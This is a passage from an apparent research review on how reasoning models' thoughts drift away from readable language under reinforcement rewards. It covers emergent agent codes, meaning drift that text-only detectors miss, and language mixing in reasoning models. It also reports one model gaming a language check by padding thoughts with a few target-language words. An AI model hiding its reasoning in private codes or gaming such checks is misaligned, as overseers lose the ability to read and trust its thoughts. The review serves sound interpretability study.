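Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a predictive reward that compares thinking with not thinking. The reward for a thought is

R = log p(x | c, T) − log q(x | c),

where x is now a single token and q is the prediction of a second network that gets no thought. The second network is a slowly updated copy of the first, which moves 0.1% of the way towards it after each training step. They call the difference information gain, and they apply it at one randomly chosen token in each document.

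The comparison has no effect on which wording training favors. Training uses each thought's reward minus the average for the 16 thoughts sampled at the same place, so the term log q(x | c), which all 16 share, cancels. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found overall scores between 38.8% and 39.5% as they varied how quickly the copy updates, but these differences should be noise if their code follows the published algorithm.

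Subtracting the average reward also means that training reinforces some thoughts even where no thought helps. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four thoughts whose rewards are −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four make the prediction worse than not thinking, but the last is 0.25 above the average, so training makes it more likely. They defend this because shifting probability towards the least harmful thought improves the expected reward. The consequence for drift is that training keeps selecting among wordings even where the differences between thoughts are mostly accidental.

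RLP differs from Quiet-STaR mainly in having no mixing head and no ordinary prediction loss. Its reward adjusts the network only through the tokens of the thoughts, so the network gets no direct training in how to interpret them. Its interpretation can still change, because the same weights produce and interpret the thoughts, but a new abbreviation would have to help prediction with little change in how the network interprets text. This should keep the thoughts closer to language that the pretrained network already understands. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not discuss RLP in these terms.

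The starting conditions also favour ordinary prose over the clipped notes of Fast Quiet-STaR. A prompt asks the model to think briefly about what should come next and then to continue the text in the style of the passage. The thoughts may run to 2,048 tokens. With that limit, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the trained models, averaged 42.2% across seven maths and science benchmarks, compared with 34.0% before training. It averaged 24.7% with a limit of 512 tokens and 11.5% with 64.

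Hatamizadeh and colleagues print one thought, which follows a news story about a school competition to design Christmas ornaments. The story stops at "The four winning classes will". The thought begins "The article is outlining contest logistics", followed by a prediction that the next sentence will add a detail, such as what the winners receive, and an instruction to keep the neutral tone of the news. The English is fluent, but the prediction is slightly wrong, because the story stops mid-sentence and the next words have to finish that sentence.

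The example also fits poorly with Hatamizadeh and colleagues' description of the thoughts. They say the thoughts resemble scratch work in the tone of the passage and contain no commentary about the text, but the example begins by describing what the article is doing.

They checked readability by reading 50 randomly chosen thoughts, which they found consistently grammatical and relevant to the passage. A random sample is better evidence than thoughts chosen because they helped prediction. But they give no scores or criteria, and they did not compare the thoughts with those of the untrained model or ask anyone outside the project to read them. Even if all 50 were flawless, as many as 6% of all the thoughts could plausibly be unreadable.

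They offer a second, much weaker argument. They note that training on an external reward often makes a model drift away from natural language, but argue that RLP is different because its reward is the log-probability of real text. As evidence they report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 5.83 to 4.48 after training, so the trained model predicts ordinary text better.

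Perplexity on Wikipedia measures how well the model predicts sentences that people wrote, not what language its thoughts are in. A model that thought in a private code could improve on it just as much. Perplexity would be relevant if Hatamizadeh and colleagues had measured it on the thoughts themselves, for instance under the untrained model.

They also tried a direct anchor, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model. At both strengths they tested, the overall score fell from 42.2% to about 41.4%. They left the penalty out because it also used more memory and made each step slower. The 0.8-point drop is small, and some of it may be ordinary variation, since sampling 32 thoughts at each place instead of 16 lowered the score by 0.4 points. They did not report whether the penalty changed the wording of the thoughts.

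### Reinforcement Pre-Training and a right-or-wrong reward

Reinforcement Pre-Training, by Dong and colleagues, replaces the log-probability with an outcome reward for predicting what comes next in a document. The model reads part of the document, thinks, and then commits to a prediction. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at one of that continuation's token boundaries, and 0 otherwise. If the text is "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size", only "size" or a longer correct continuation earns the reward.

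The reward prevents one version of the copying shortcut, because a thought that names the next word gets no reward unless the model also gives that word as its prediction and the word is right. But the reward restricts the wording of thoughts no more than a predictive reward does. Dong and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero and used the same small learning rate as Quiet-STaR, though they trained for 1,000 steps.

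The starting model does the most to keep the thoughts from drifting. Dong and colleagues began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to write long chains of thought in English. Before further training, it found the right token 3.3% of the time on the easiest set of test positions when it reasoned first, compared with 41.6% when it simply predicted the most likely token. After training, the reasoning version reached 45.1%. The state of its thoughts is more interesting because training changed the model's behaviour so much.

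The printed thoughts are still in fluent English. One, about a lesson on the length of vectors, lists "examples," "steps" and "methods" as possible next words because educational pages often use them after a formula. It starts with "Okay", changes direction with "Wait", and refers to "the user", although the model only has a document to continue. These habits come from the starting model and have survived the training. Another thought moves between fractions, LaTeX symbols and multiplication signs without getting very far. It is hard to follow because the reasoning is confused, but every sentence is still English.

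Dong and colleagues shortened these examples with ellipses, so readers cannot judge the thoughts in full. They also counted phrases that suggest different kinds of reasoning in 200 responses from the trained model as it predicted tokens and 200 from the starting model as it solved maths problems, but they did not assess readability. The trained model used phrases that suggest a hypothesis, such as "probably" and "something like", 161.8% more often than the starting model.

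The models being compared differed in both task and training. Guessing the next word of a document calls for more hypotheses than solving an equation, so the starting model might have shown a similar increase on the new task. The counts show that familiar English words remained common, but not whether those words kept their usual meanings, since a garbled thought can also contain "probably".

### When the thoughts shrink to almost nothing

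*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) applies the log-probability reward to questions and answers. The model reads a question and writes a thought, and its reward is the log-probability that it then gives to a reference answer. The model doesn't have to write an answer during training, and no program is needed to check one. The paper tests this on Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models, with maths problems that have checkable answers and with longer material that has none, such as proofs and general instructions.

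In every setting, the thoughts became shorter at the start of training. They later became longer again on problems with checkable answers, but stayed very short on the longer answers. There, the method did about as well as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the answer without a thought. Rewards based on plain probability, or on whether the answer was right, did not shorten the thoughts on checkable problems.

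A property of the logarithm may explain part of this. The guessing model described earlier gave the true word a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Its average is 0.5, so under a reward based on plain probability it scores the same as a model that always gives 0.5. Under a log-probability reward, the guessing model averages −1.20 and the steady one −0.69. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the average log-probability over thoughts can never exceed the logarithm of the average probability. The two are equal only when the prediction does not depend on which thought the model wrote. Where thoughts add little, a log-probability reward therefore favours thoughts that make no difference, and the simplest of these is a very short one. On maths problems, a good thought can raise the probability of the answer enough to outweigh this penalty, which would explain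 why the thoughts grow back.

RLP also uses a log-probability, yet it benefited from thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens. The difference may lie in how each method trains the reader. In the notation used here, Kwiatkowski and colleagues write the gradient of the average reward as

E[ log p(x | c, T) · ∇ log p(T | c) + ∇ log p(x | c, T) ],

where c is now the question and x the reference answer. The left-hand term adjusts the writer, by making thoughts more or less likely according to their reward. The right-hand term is ordinary supervised training on the answer, given the question and the thought. It teaches the network to produce the answer whatever the thought contains, and as the network gets better at this, the thought has less left to contribute. RLP uses only the left-hand term. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two methods also differ in their data and in how much text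 each thought has to predict.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the thoughts from shrinking by adding a reward for length and a KL penalty. Both preserved the thoughts, but performance fell. They measure performance by how often the model answers correctly and by the log-probability of the reference answers. On those measures, a longer thought that doesn't make the answer more probable has no benefit, even if it is easy to read.

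## Language drift between agents trained to communicate

Researchers studying emergent communication measured language drift in detail years before anyone trained thoughts on web pages. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) defines emergent communication as learning to communicate by interacting with other agents on a shared task. An agent is a network that receives an input, sends messages and acts. The reward depends on whether the agents succeed and, like a predictive reward, does not depend directly on their wording. Some of these experiments ran for many thousands of steps and had a correct English sentence to compare each message with.

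### Codes invented from scratch

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to move to the red landmark, and could send any of 20 symbols that initially had no meaning. All the agents shared one reward. They learned to use separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and, in larger groups, one another. Their average reward in tests was −0.39, compared with −0.92 for agents that could not send symbols.

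The tidy vocabulary depended a good deal on extra terms in the reward. Agents were penalized for each symbol and rewarded for using symbols that were already popular and for predicting each other's goals. The vocabulary also depended on context. When there was only one landmark, the agents formed no symbol for it, because the listener already knew where to go.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which one agent sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values. The other agent must find out two of these attributes over two rounds, in which each agent sends one symbol per round. When both agents had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a filled red triangle.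 The agents earned nearly perfect rewards in training but succeeded only 25.6% of the time on objects they had not seen.

Even with only three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, one for each attribute value, the agents still did not use a separate symbol for each value. They gave symbols fixed meanings only when the answering agent had just four symbols and no memory between rounds. In that setting, one answer to the colour question always meant blue.

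So the reward produced something like words only when the channel was very narrow. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a much wider channel, so the English in its thoughts must come from pretraining. Experiments that start with agents that already know English are therefore more relevant.

### A translation game with a predictive reward

The negotiation bots in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) are an early case. Lee and colleagues cite them as evidence that agents pretrained on human language can quickly diverge from it once an external reward drives their training. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) reports that the bots' training data had 5,805 dialogues, and uses perplexity to judge how human-like a negotiating model is. But a negotiator can say many different things at each turn, so it is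 hard to tell a bad sentence from an unusual move.

Lee and colleagues solved this with translation, where the meaning of every message is known in advance. One agent reads a French sentence and writes an English one. A second agent reads only the English and translates it into German. They pretrained both agents separately on a general translation dataset, then trained them together on image captions that exist in all three languages. The first agent's reward was

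R = log p(German sentence | English message),

where the German sentence is the one a person wrote and the probability comes from the second agent. This is a predictive reward in the sense used for thoughts, with the English message in the place of the thought. The second agent learned at the same time to predict the German from whatever English it received.

The main measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short runs of words match a human translation. The German score measures success at the task, and the English score measures drift. In the table, the language-model term rewards English messages to which a model trained on Wikipedia text assigns high probability. The image term rewards messages that let another model pick out the captioned picture.

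| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, predictive reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With the image term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With the language-model term | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both terms | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With only the predictive reward, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and repeated "table" several more times. The second agent still wrote the German for "an older man in a black shirt". Lee and colleagues had to cap the length of the English because nothing rewarded the first agent for stopping.

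Training only the second agent, which left the English unchanged, produced 6.1 of the 8.2 points gained in German, so the drift added little. The agents whose English Lee and colleagues constrained also translated better than those that could write anything. The unconstrained agents could have sent the same messages, so the constraint must have helped training find a better solution, or one that worked better on new sentences. The strange text in this game looks more like the result of unstable training than an efficient code.

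Hatamizadeh and colleagues argued for RLP that a reward based on the log-probability of real text should not cause drift. The German captions were real text, and the English drifted anyway. The comparison is imperfect because German sentences give the first agent no examples of good English, whereas in RLP the same weights write the thought and predict the text, usually in the same language.

### Drift in form and drift in meaning

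The language-model term repaired the grammar of the messages better than their content. Lee and colleagues checked how often the first agent used a word that appeared in the human translation. The language-model term raised this rate from 57% to 72% for words such as "the" and "a", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns and from 17% to 18% for verbs. For adjectives, the rate fell from 32% to 21%. In the caption about the old man, the agent trained with the language-model term wrote a nearly grammatical sentence but left out "black", and the German translation omitted the colour too.

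Lee and colleagues give the example of a message meant to say "2 elephants and 1 lion". The first agent could send "democracy is a political system" instead, and communication would still succeed if the second agent had learned to read that sentence as the intended message. A language-model term would not prevent this relabelling, because the sentence is good English.

Individual words also changed meaning. In one run, the first agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions where the human translation had "child", and the second agent could still write the German word for child. No training example linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on the new meaning while training together. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps less often with the language-model term and found none with both terms. The picture gives "child" a meaning outside the two agents, which researchers call grounding.

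*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) measured both kinds of drift and also tested whether people understand the messages. The speaker sees two similar pictures and describes one of them. A listener sees both and must choose the one described, so guessing succeeds 50% of the time. The paper measures success both with the listener that trained alongside the speaker and with people. The last column gives the average log-probability of the message under an ordinary language model, where a more negative number means less ordinary text.

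| How the speaker learned | Trained partner | People | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on the reward | 98% | 50% | not reported |
| From human captions only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Captions first, then the reward | 82% | 62% | −442 |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Reward chooses among 20 captions | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

The speaker that learned from scratch did best with its partner but no better than chance with people. Training a captioning model on the reward made its messages less useful to people. One message began "it is camping camping" and repeated the last word many more times. Adding a KL penalty raised the human score from 62% to 69%, still below the captioning model's score before reward training.

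For the speaker in the bottom row, Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model, drew 20 captions from it, and used the reward only to train a small component that picked one. This component estimated how likely each caption was to lead a listener to the right picture. Since it could only choose from the captioning model's own sentences, it could not invent new grammar. This speaker did best among the systems that wrote their own captions. But the method needs a good caption among the 20, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a general language model, whose samples may not suit the task.

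Meaning can drift even when the speaker only chooses among sentences. A variant of this system picked "the tent is in the tree" for a picture where the tent was on the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues then ruled out any remaining bad English by having the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture. As they let the reward change more of the two networks, the trained partner got better at identifying the picture from the caption, but people got worse at it.

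| Parts that the reward could change | Trained partner | People |
|---|---|---|
| The choosing component | 88% | 92% |
| That and the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| That and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still chose correctly. The sentence had apparently come to mean something more to the two agents, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or even that the picture was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. It resembles the "wait" that Baherwani and colleagues' model used as a private cue. Because the sentence is fluent, true and written by a person, a detector can't find the drift from the text alone and would have to examine how the reader uses the words.

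The drop from 92% to 88% among people is fairly small. If each figure is based on 400 judgments, as in the main experiment, the drop is just under two standard errors, so some of it may be due to chance. The partner's gain is larger and fits the same explanation.

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a listener to understand human-written captions, froze it, and used it to reward four of the speakers. People's success rate rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with a KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% and from 86% to 87% for two that chose among captions. It fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned from captions and the reward together. A frozen listener can't adapt to the speaker, so the two can't develop a private code, though the speaker may still learn to use quirks in how the listener interprets captions.

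### Continued supervised training and seeded iterated learning

Another way to preserve English is to keep training on human examples while the agents pursue the reward. The combined loss is the task loss plus α times the supervised loss, where α sets how much the human examples count. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) compared this with their own method in the French–English–German game. They replaced REINFORCE with a training technique that passes the second agent's gradient back through the English words to the first agent, and the English drifted just as badly. The last column shows how often a separate model could use the English message to pick the right picture out of 20.

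| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Human examples, α = 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Human examples, α = 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Human examples, α = 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

The English drifted when α was small, and the German score fell by almost three points when α was large. At α = 1, the agents kept their English and did no worse on the task.

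Seeded iterated learning uses no human examples after pretraining. Each round starts from the current pair of agents, the student, and goes as follows:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task for 4,000 steps.
2. Have the teacher translate French sentences into English, always choosing its most probable next word.
3. Train the student's first agent to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
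4. Train the student's second agent for 300 steps to understand the new English, then start the next round.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner who sees only a few examples picks up the regular patterns and misses the odd ones. Neural networks can memorise a small set of examples, including the odd ones, so Lu and colleagues limited the number of imitation steps instead of the number of examples. In most rounds, the student's English after imitation was more probable under an ordinary language model than the teacher's.

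Lu and colleagues trained students to imitate a teacher in a toy game with made-up words. A student that copied only the teacher's most probable messages stayed close to the original language even after long imitation. When the student copied all of the teacher's probabilities, longer imitation made its language worse, presumably because the full probabilities carry more of the teacher's drift.

The method suppresses drift without removing its cause. When Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary task training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. Any similar method for thoughts would probably have to be applied for as long as the reward was.

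Some of the preserved English was still poor. For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the student wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of translations. When the judges could see the French, they preferred seeded iterated learning to task-only training in 88% of comparisons, but they preferred human captions to seeded iterated learning in 77%. They preferred seeded iterated learning to the pretrained agents in 60%, which could easily be chance with so few comparisons (p = 0.21).

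Continued supervised training looked worse over a longer run. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues trained for about 200,000 steps. In repeated runs, the English score of the agents that kept seeing human examples collapsed after about 150,000 steps. The earlier paper reported each method at its best German score, so its table would not have shown a later collapse. A larger α delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

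Lu and colleagues suggested that the collapse might come from a conflict between the two losses. They measured the angle between the losses' gradients. Early in training the gradients were unrelated on average, but they began to point in opposite directions when the English collapsed. The human examples came from talks and the task used image captions, so the losses may have favoured different kinds of English. The timing fits this explanation, but it does not show whether the conflict caused the collapse or the collapse caused the conflict.

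The combined method adds the human examples to the teacher's training, and the student learns only by imitation. This method avoided the collapse, kept a similar German score and ended with the highest English score of the methods compared.

The same study found that models trained with seeded iterated learning alone produced probable English but gave a lower probability to human-written sentences. By Sullivan and Koller's definition, a model that writes such a narrow range of safe sentences has drifted, even if each sentence looks normal. Scoring only a model's own thoughts with a reference model would not detect this drift.

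### Conventions between large language models

The agents in these games were small. The translators of Lee and colleagues had one recurrent layer with 256 units, and their English was already weak after pretraining. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained modern models to describe images to a listener over several rounds. Without this training, Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct described the images successfully but did not shorten its messages and kept changing its wording. Models rewarded for success alone repeated whole messages without shortening them. Models that were also penalized for their messages shortened them and reused words from earlier rounds. One of these models stopped mentioning kites because the word did not help distinguish the two images.

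Some people also shorten their messages in such games. The agents' shortening is a form of clipping, and it required a penalty as well as a reward for success, which fits the earlier argument about limits on length. But message length and the reuse of words do not measure whether a newcomer could understand a shortened message. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) concludes that models and people form conventions among themselves, but not with each other.

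### How far the comparison with thoughts holds

The games resemble thought training in their reward and in how a writer and a reader change together. They also differ from it in ways that could make drift either more or less likely in thoughts.

The agents developed private meanings even though they had separate weights. A single network that both writes and reads its thoughts might develop them more easily, because its writer and reader adapt together. Freezing the reader would also freeze the writer, unless a separate copy does the reading. In this respect, the games probably understate the risk.

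A large language model's English should be harder to change than a small translator's, because the model is larger and has seen far more English. The training runs also differ in how far they could move the weights. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for up to 200,000 steps, so a weight could in principle move by as much as 2 if every step went the same way. The same calculation for Quiet-STaR gives 0.0001. Few weights would move steadily in one direction, but the gap is large enough that readable thoughts in Quiet-STaR are consistent with broken English in the games.

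The most important difference may be what the text has to carry. In the translation game, the second agent never sees the French, so the English message is its only source of information about the caption. It has to fit a colour, a piece of clothing and an action into a few words. A thought contains no such private information, because the writer produces it from the text so far, c, which the reader also sees. For an ideal reader with unlimited computing power,

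p(x | c, T) = p(x | c)

for every thought T, and no thought would earn any reward. Real networks benefit from thoughts because they cannot do all the necessary computation at once.

A thought therefore has less need to pack information tightly, but it can also leave out more, as Fast Quiet-STaR's "2 + 1" did. It can even become empty with little penalty, whereas agents lose the game if their messages are empty. So the games are better evidence about private codes than about empty thoughts.

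A language-model term would be easy to add to a predictive reward because it needs only a frozen model to score the text, but it would not penalize fluent sentences whose meaning has changed. Grounding would be harder to apply because it needs something outside the text, such as a picture, and most web pages contain nothing to check a thought's meaning against.

Quiet-STaR's ordinary prediction loss is already a form of continued supervised training, but a weaker one than the version in the games. The human examples in the games were correct English messages for given French sentences. A web page is an example of good prose but not of a good thought about that page, and nobody has a large collection of such thoughts.

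Seeded iterated learning is attractive because it needs no pictures or human-written thoughts. But it relies on the student being trained too briefly to learn the teacher's oddities. A large pretrained model can pick up a new style from few examples, so it might learn the oddities within 200 steps of imitation.

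## Language mixing in models trained on outcome rewards

The small translation agents lost much of their English when trained on reward alone. Large reasoning models have kept theirs far better, but several models trained on outcome rewards switch between human languages in the middle of a thought. Researchers have counted these switches, blocked them and rewarded models for avoiding them, which gives some idea of how much performance models lose when they have to think in one language.

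### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero from its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed a required layout. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But R1-Zero's thoughts were hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to V3-Base's training text, which is multilingual and contains especially large amounts of those two languages.

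For R1, the next model, DeepSeek changed both the training examples and the reward. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's thoughts in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more of them, using these as examples. The language model also translated each thought into the language of its question. Later, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples from a partly trained R1, excluding those whose thoughts had mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

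During reinforcement learning, R1 also received a language-consistency reward:

R = (words of the thought in the target language) / (all words of the thought).

A 500-word thought in Chinese with 20 English words gets a language consistency score of 0.96. DeepSeek adds this score to the rest of the reward, in which a correct maths answer earns 1. The 20 English words therefore lower the reward by 0.04, but including them still increases the expected total if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than four percentage points. The score also ignores grammar and sense, so o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy" would get full marks as English.

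DeepSeek says the language reward slightly lowers performance, and the latest version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the test. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned from R1's outputs, with and without the reward. The language consistency of the thoughts stayed stable with the reward but steadily declined during training without it. Scores on a maths benchmark were comparable, and scores on a coding benchmark were slightly lower with the reward.

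This loss is weak evidence that mixing helps models reason, though other researchers have cited it as a sign of that. It appeared on one of two benchmarks, in a model about a hundredth the size of R1, and DeepSeek reports it in a plot without giving the figures in the text.

### How often models switch

Li, Xin and colleagues report the most detailed counts of language switching in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025). They gave models from two families the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark in both Chinese and English. They removed formulas, function names and single letters from the output, then counted every switch between the two languages. The table shows the results for Chinese prompts.

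| Model | Answers with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (pretraining only) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no outcome reward) | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (outcome reward) | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B (outcome reward, newer) | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

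For English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in only 0.6% of answers, and R1 never did, so the mixing is mostly English appearing in Chinese thoughts. The 77.4% figure also makes the mixing sound more extensive than it is, because a long Chinese answer counts as mixed if it contains one English word or ends with the English label "Final Answer". More than 95% of the tokens were in Chinese.

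Li and colleagues point out that R1-Zero switches less often than R1 in their test, contrary to DeepSeek's account, and suggest that this may be because they always took the most probable next token. But the last column shows that R1-Zero wrote about twice as large a share of its tokens outside Chinese as R1 did. In answers where R1-Zero switched, it did so about twice on average, which fits switching to English for one long passage and then back. R1 switched about 16 times in such answers, probably for a word or two each time. DeepSeek's reward penalises the share of foreign words, not the number of switches, so R1's behaviour may be close to what the reward specified.

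### What happens when a model must keep to one language

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from generating English tokens outside formulas. Its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, or about 28 problems (p = 0.0017). On 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is better at these questions in Chinese and that switching to English lowers its accuracy on them.

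The restriction is crude, as they acknowledge. If it blocks a word the model was about to write, such as "undefined", the model has to continue with a less probable word, and this disturbance may account for some of the 5.6 points.

Li and colleagues also intervened on single language switches in the examination questions. They either blocked a switch the model was about to make or forced one where it was undecided, then let it finish the answer. Among 2,670 such cases, the switch made no difference to correctness in 76%, helped in 14% and hurt in 10%. Changing almost any word can change the rest of an answer, so some of the helpful and harmful cases must be due to chance. They then trained a small classifier to allow only the helpful switches, and accuracy on these questions rose by 2.92 percentage points. That is less than one question in each of the five random splits, which had about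 24 test questions each.

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 responses from 15 models in 18 languages and estimated how features of language switching relate to correct answers, adjusting for the model, the language and the difficulty of the question. The density of switching, meaning the chance that the next token is in a different language from the last, had no significant effect. Accurate switching, where the foreign words have the right meaning, was associated with correct answers, while fluent switching, where the mixture sounds natural, was associated with wrong ones. Responses to Burmese prompts, for example, mixed languages smoothly but often used the wrong terms.

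The density result did not hold in their larger analysis of 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, where dense switching was associated with wrong answers. The accuracy and fluency results held. Responses mainly in English showed the strongest association, with odds of being correct about 1.5 times those of responses mainly in the prompt's language. These are all correlations, and a model might switch constantly because it is already stuck. The fluency scores come from another language model, whose ratings agreed only moderately with an existing set of human-evaluated scores (a rank correlation of 0.45).

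The two studies can be reconciled. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages only about once every 217 tokens, and borrowing an occasional English word can help, although switching back and forth between languages does not.

Some of the benefit may come from thinking in a language the model is better at, whether or not the thought mixes languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* restricted models' thoughts on logic puzzles to particular scripts. For Hindi prompts, forcing models to think in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, and thinking in the prompt's own script gave the worst results for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters did no better than allowing only one.

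### Rewarding a single language

Mistral built its reasoning model Magistral to think and answer in the user's language. *Magistral* (2025) reports that Magistral Medium scored 4.3 to 9.9% lower on AIME 2024 in six other languages than in English, a difference of one to three questions. Mistral suggests that constraining the language of the thoughts may have caused this. But the base model's scores dropped by about as much, so the constraint may have had very little effect.

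The constraint also works unevenly. In one test in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), Magistral Small thought in the prompt's language for 97.6% of German prompts, 93.5% of Spanish and 77.6% of French, but only 3.2% of Bengali and none of the Arabic. In the same test, a prefix forced another model, Qwen3.5-4B, to think in the prompt's language. Its score fell from 26.4 to 24.0 in German, where the model is already strong, and from 27.1 to 5.6 in Bengali, where it is weak.

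Longer training seems to reduce the accuracy that models lose by thinking in the prompt's language instead of English. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine small models in 11 languages with an outcome reward, plus a bonus for thinking either in English or in the language of the prompt. The bonus was worth half as much as a correct answer, and models received it only when they answered correctly. The models rewarded for thinking in the prompt's language did so 94.9% of the time in the languages they had trained on. Across models, English thinking was ahead by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, with larger gaps for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Earlier studies that forced models to think in the prompt's language, with little or no training in it, had found losses of 10 points or more.

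These averages probably understate the difficulty, because they omit the cases where the language would have been hardest to teach. A reward can only reinforce thoughts that the model sometimes produces, so Dobler and colleagues trained native-language thinking only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial thoughts were already in that language. For most of the Qwen3 models that had been trained further after pretraining, only Chinese met this threshold.

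*Think Natively* (2025) removed the reward for using the question's language from the training of M-Thinker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy improved, but the model answered every question in English.

The form of the reward also matters. *LANG* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the language, layout and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. *ReasonXL* (2026) uses a language identification program to score the thought and the visible answer separately, and gives the thought more weight. A program that returns a single verdict for a whole response is easy to fool. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker often wrote thoughts full of Chinese and English with just enough of the target language to pass, such as a maths solution with a few Thai words around Chinese text and formulas. DeepSeek's word count would have caught this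 mixing. M-Thinker's training also rewarded thoughts that a stronger model judged good, and its best reasoning was in English and Chinese.

### Why models mix languages

Multilingual training data is clearly necessary for language mixing, and it explains which languages appear. Qwen2.5-32B mixed Chinese and English in 14.8% of its answers before any reward training. But pretraining doesn't explain why the rate fell to 8.8% after supervised and preference training and reached 77.4% in a model of the same family trained on outcome rewards.

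Supervised training can also increase mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line is in one language and grows as the languages become more evenly balanced. Entropy rose from 0.07 in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.23 in the version trained on R1's outputs, and two Qwen models showed smaller rises. Mixing increased even though DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language thoughts out of that training data, probably because the examples were mostly in English and Chinese. A model trained on them would tend to reason in those languages even when the question is in French or Arabic.

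Token efficiency is a popular but less well supported explanation for language mixing. Li and colleagues note that QwQ-32B-Preview writes "undefined" as one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two. But an outcome reward does not penalize extra tokens unless the thought reaches the length limit. English also doesn't generally save the model tokens, since its answers on MATH500 averaged 2,093 tokens for Chinese prompts and 2,224 for English prompts. Precision may be a better explanation for this word, because one of the Chinese equivalents can also mean "meaningless".

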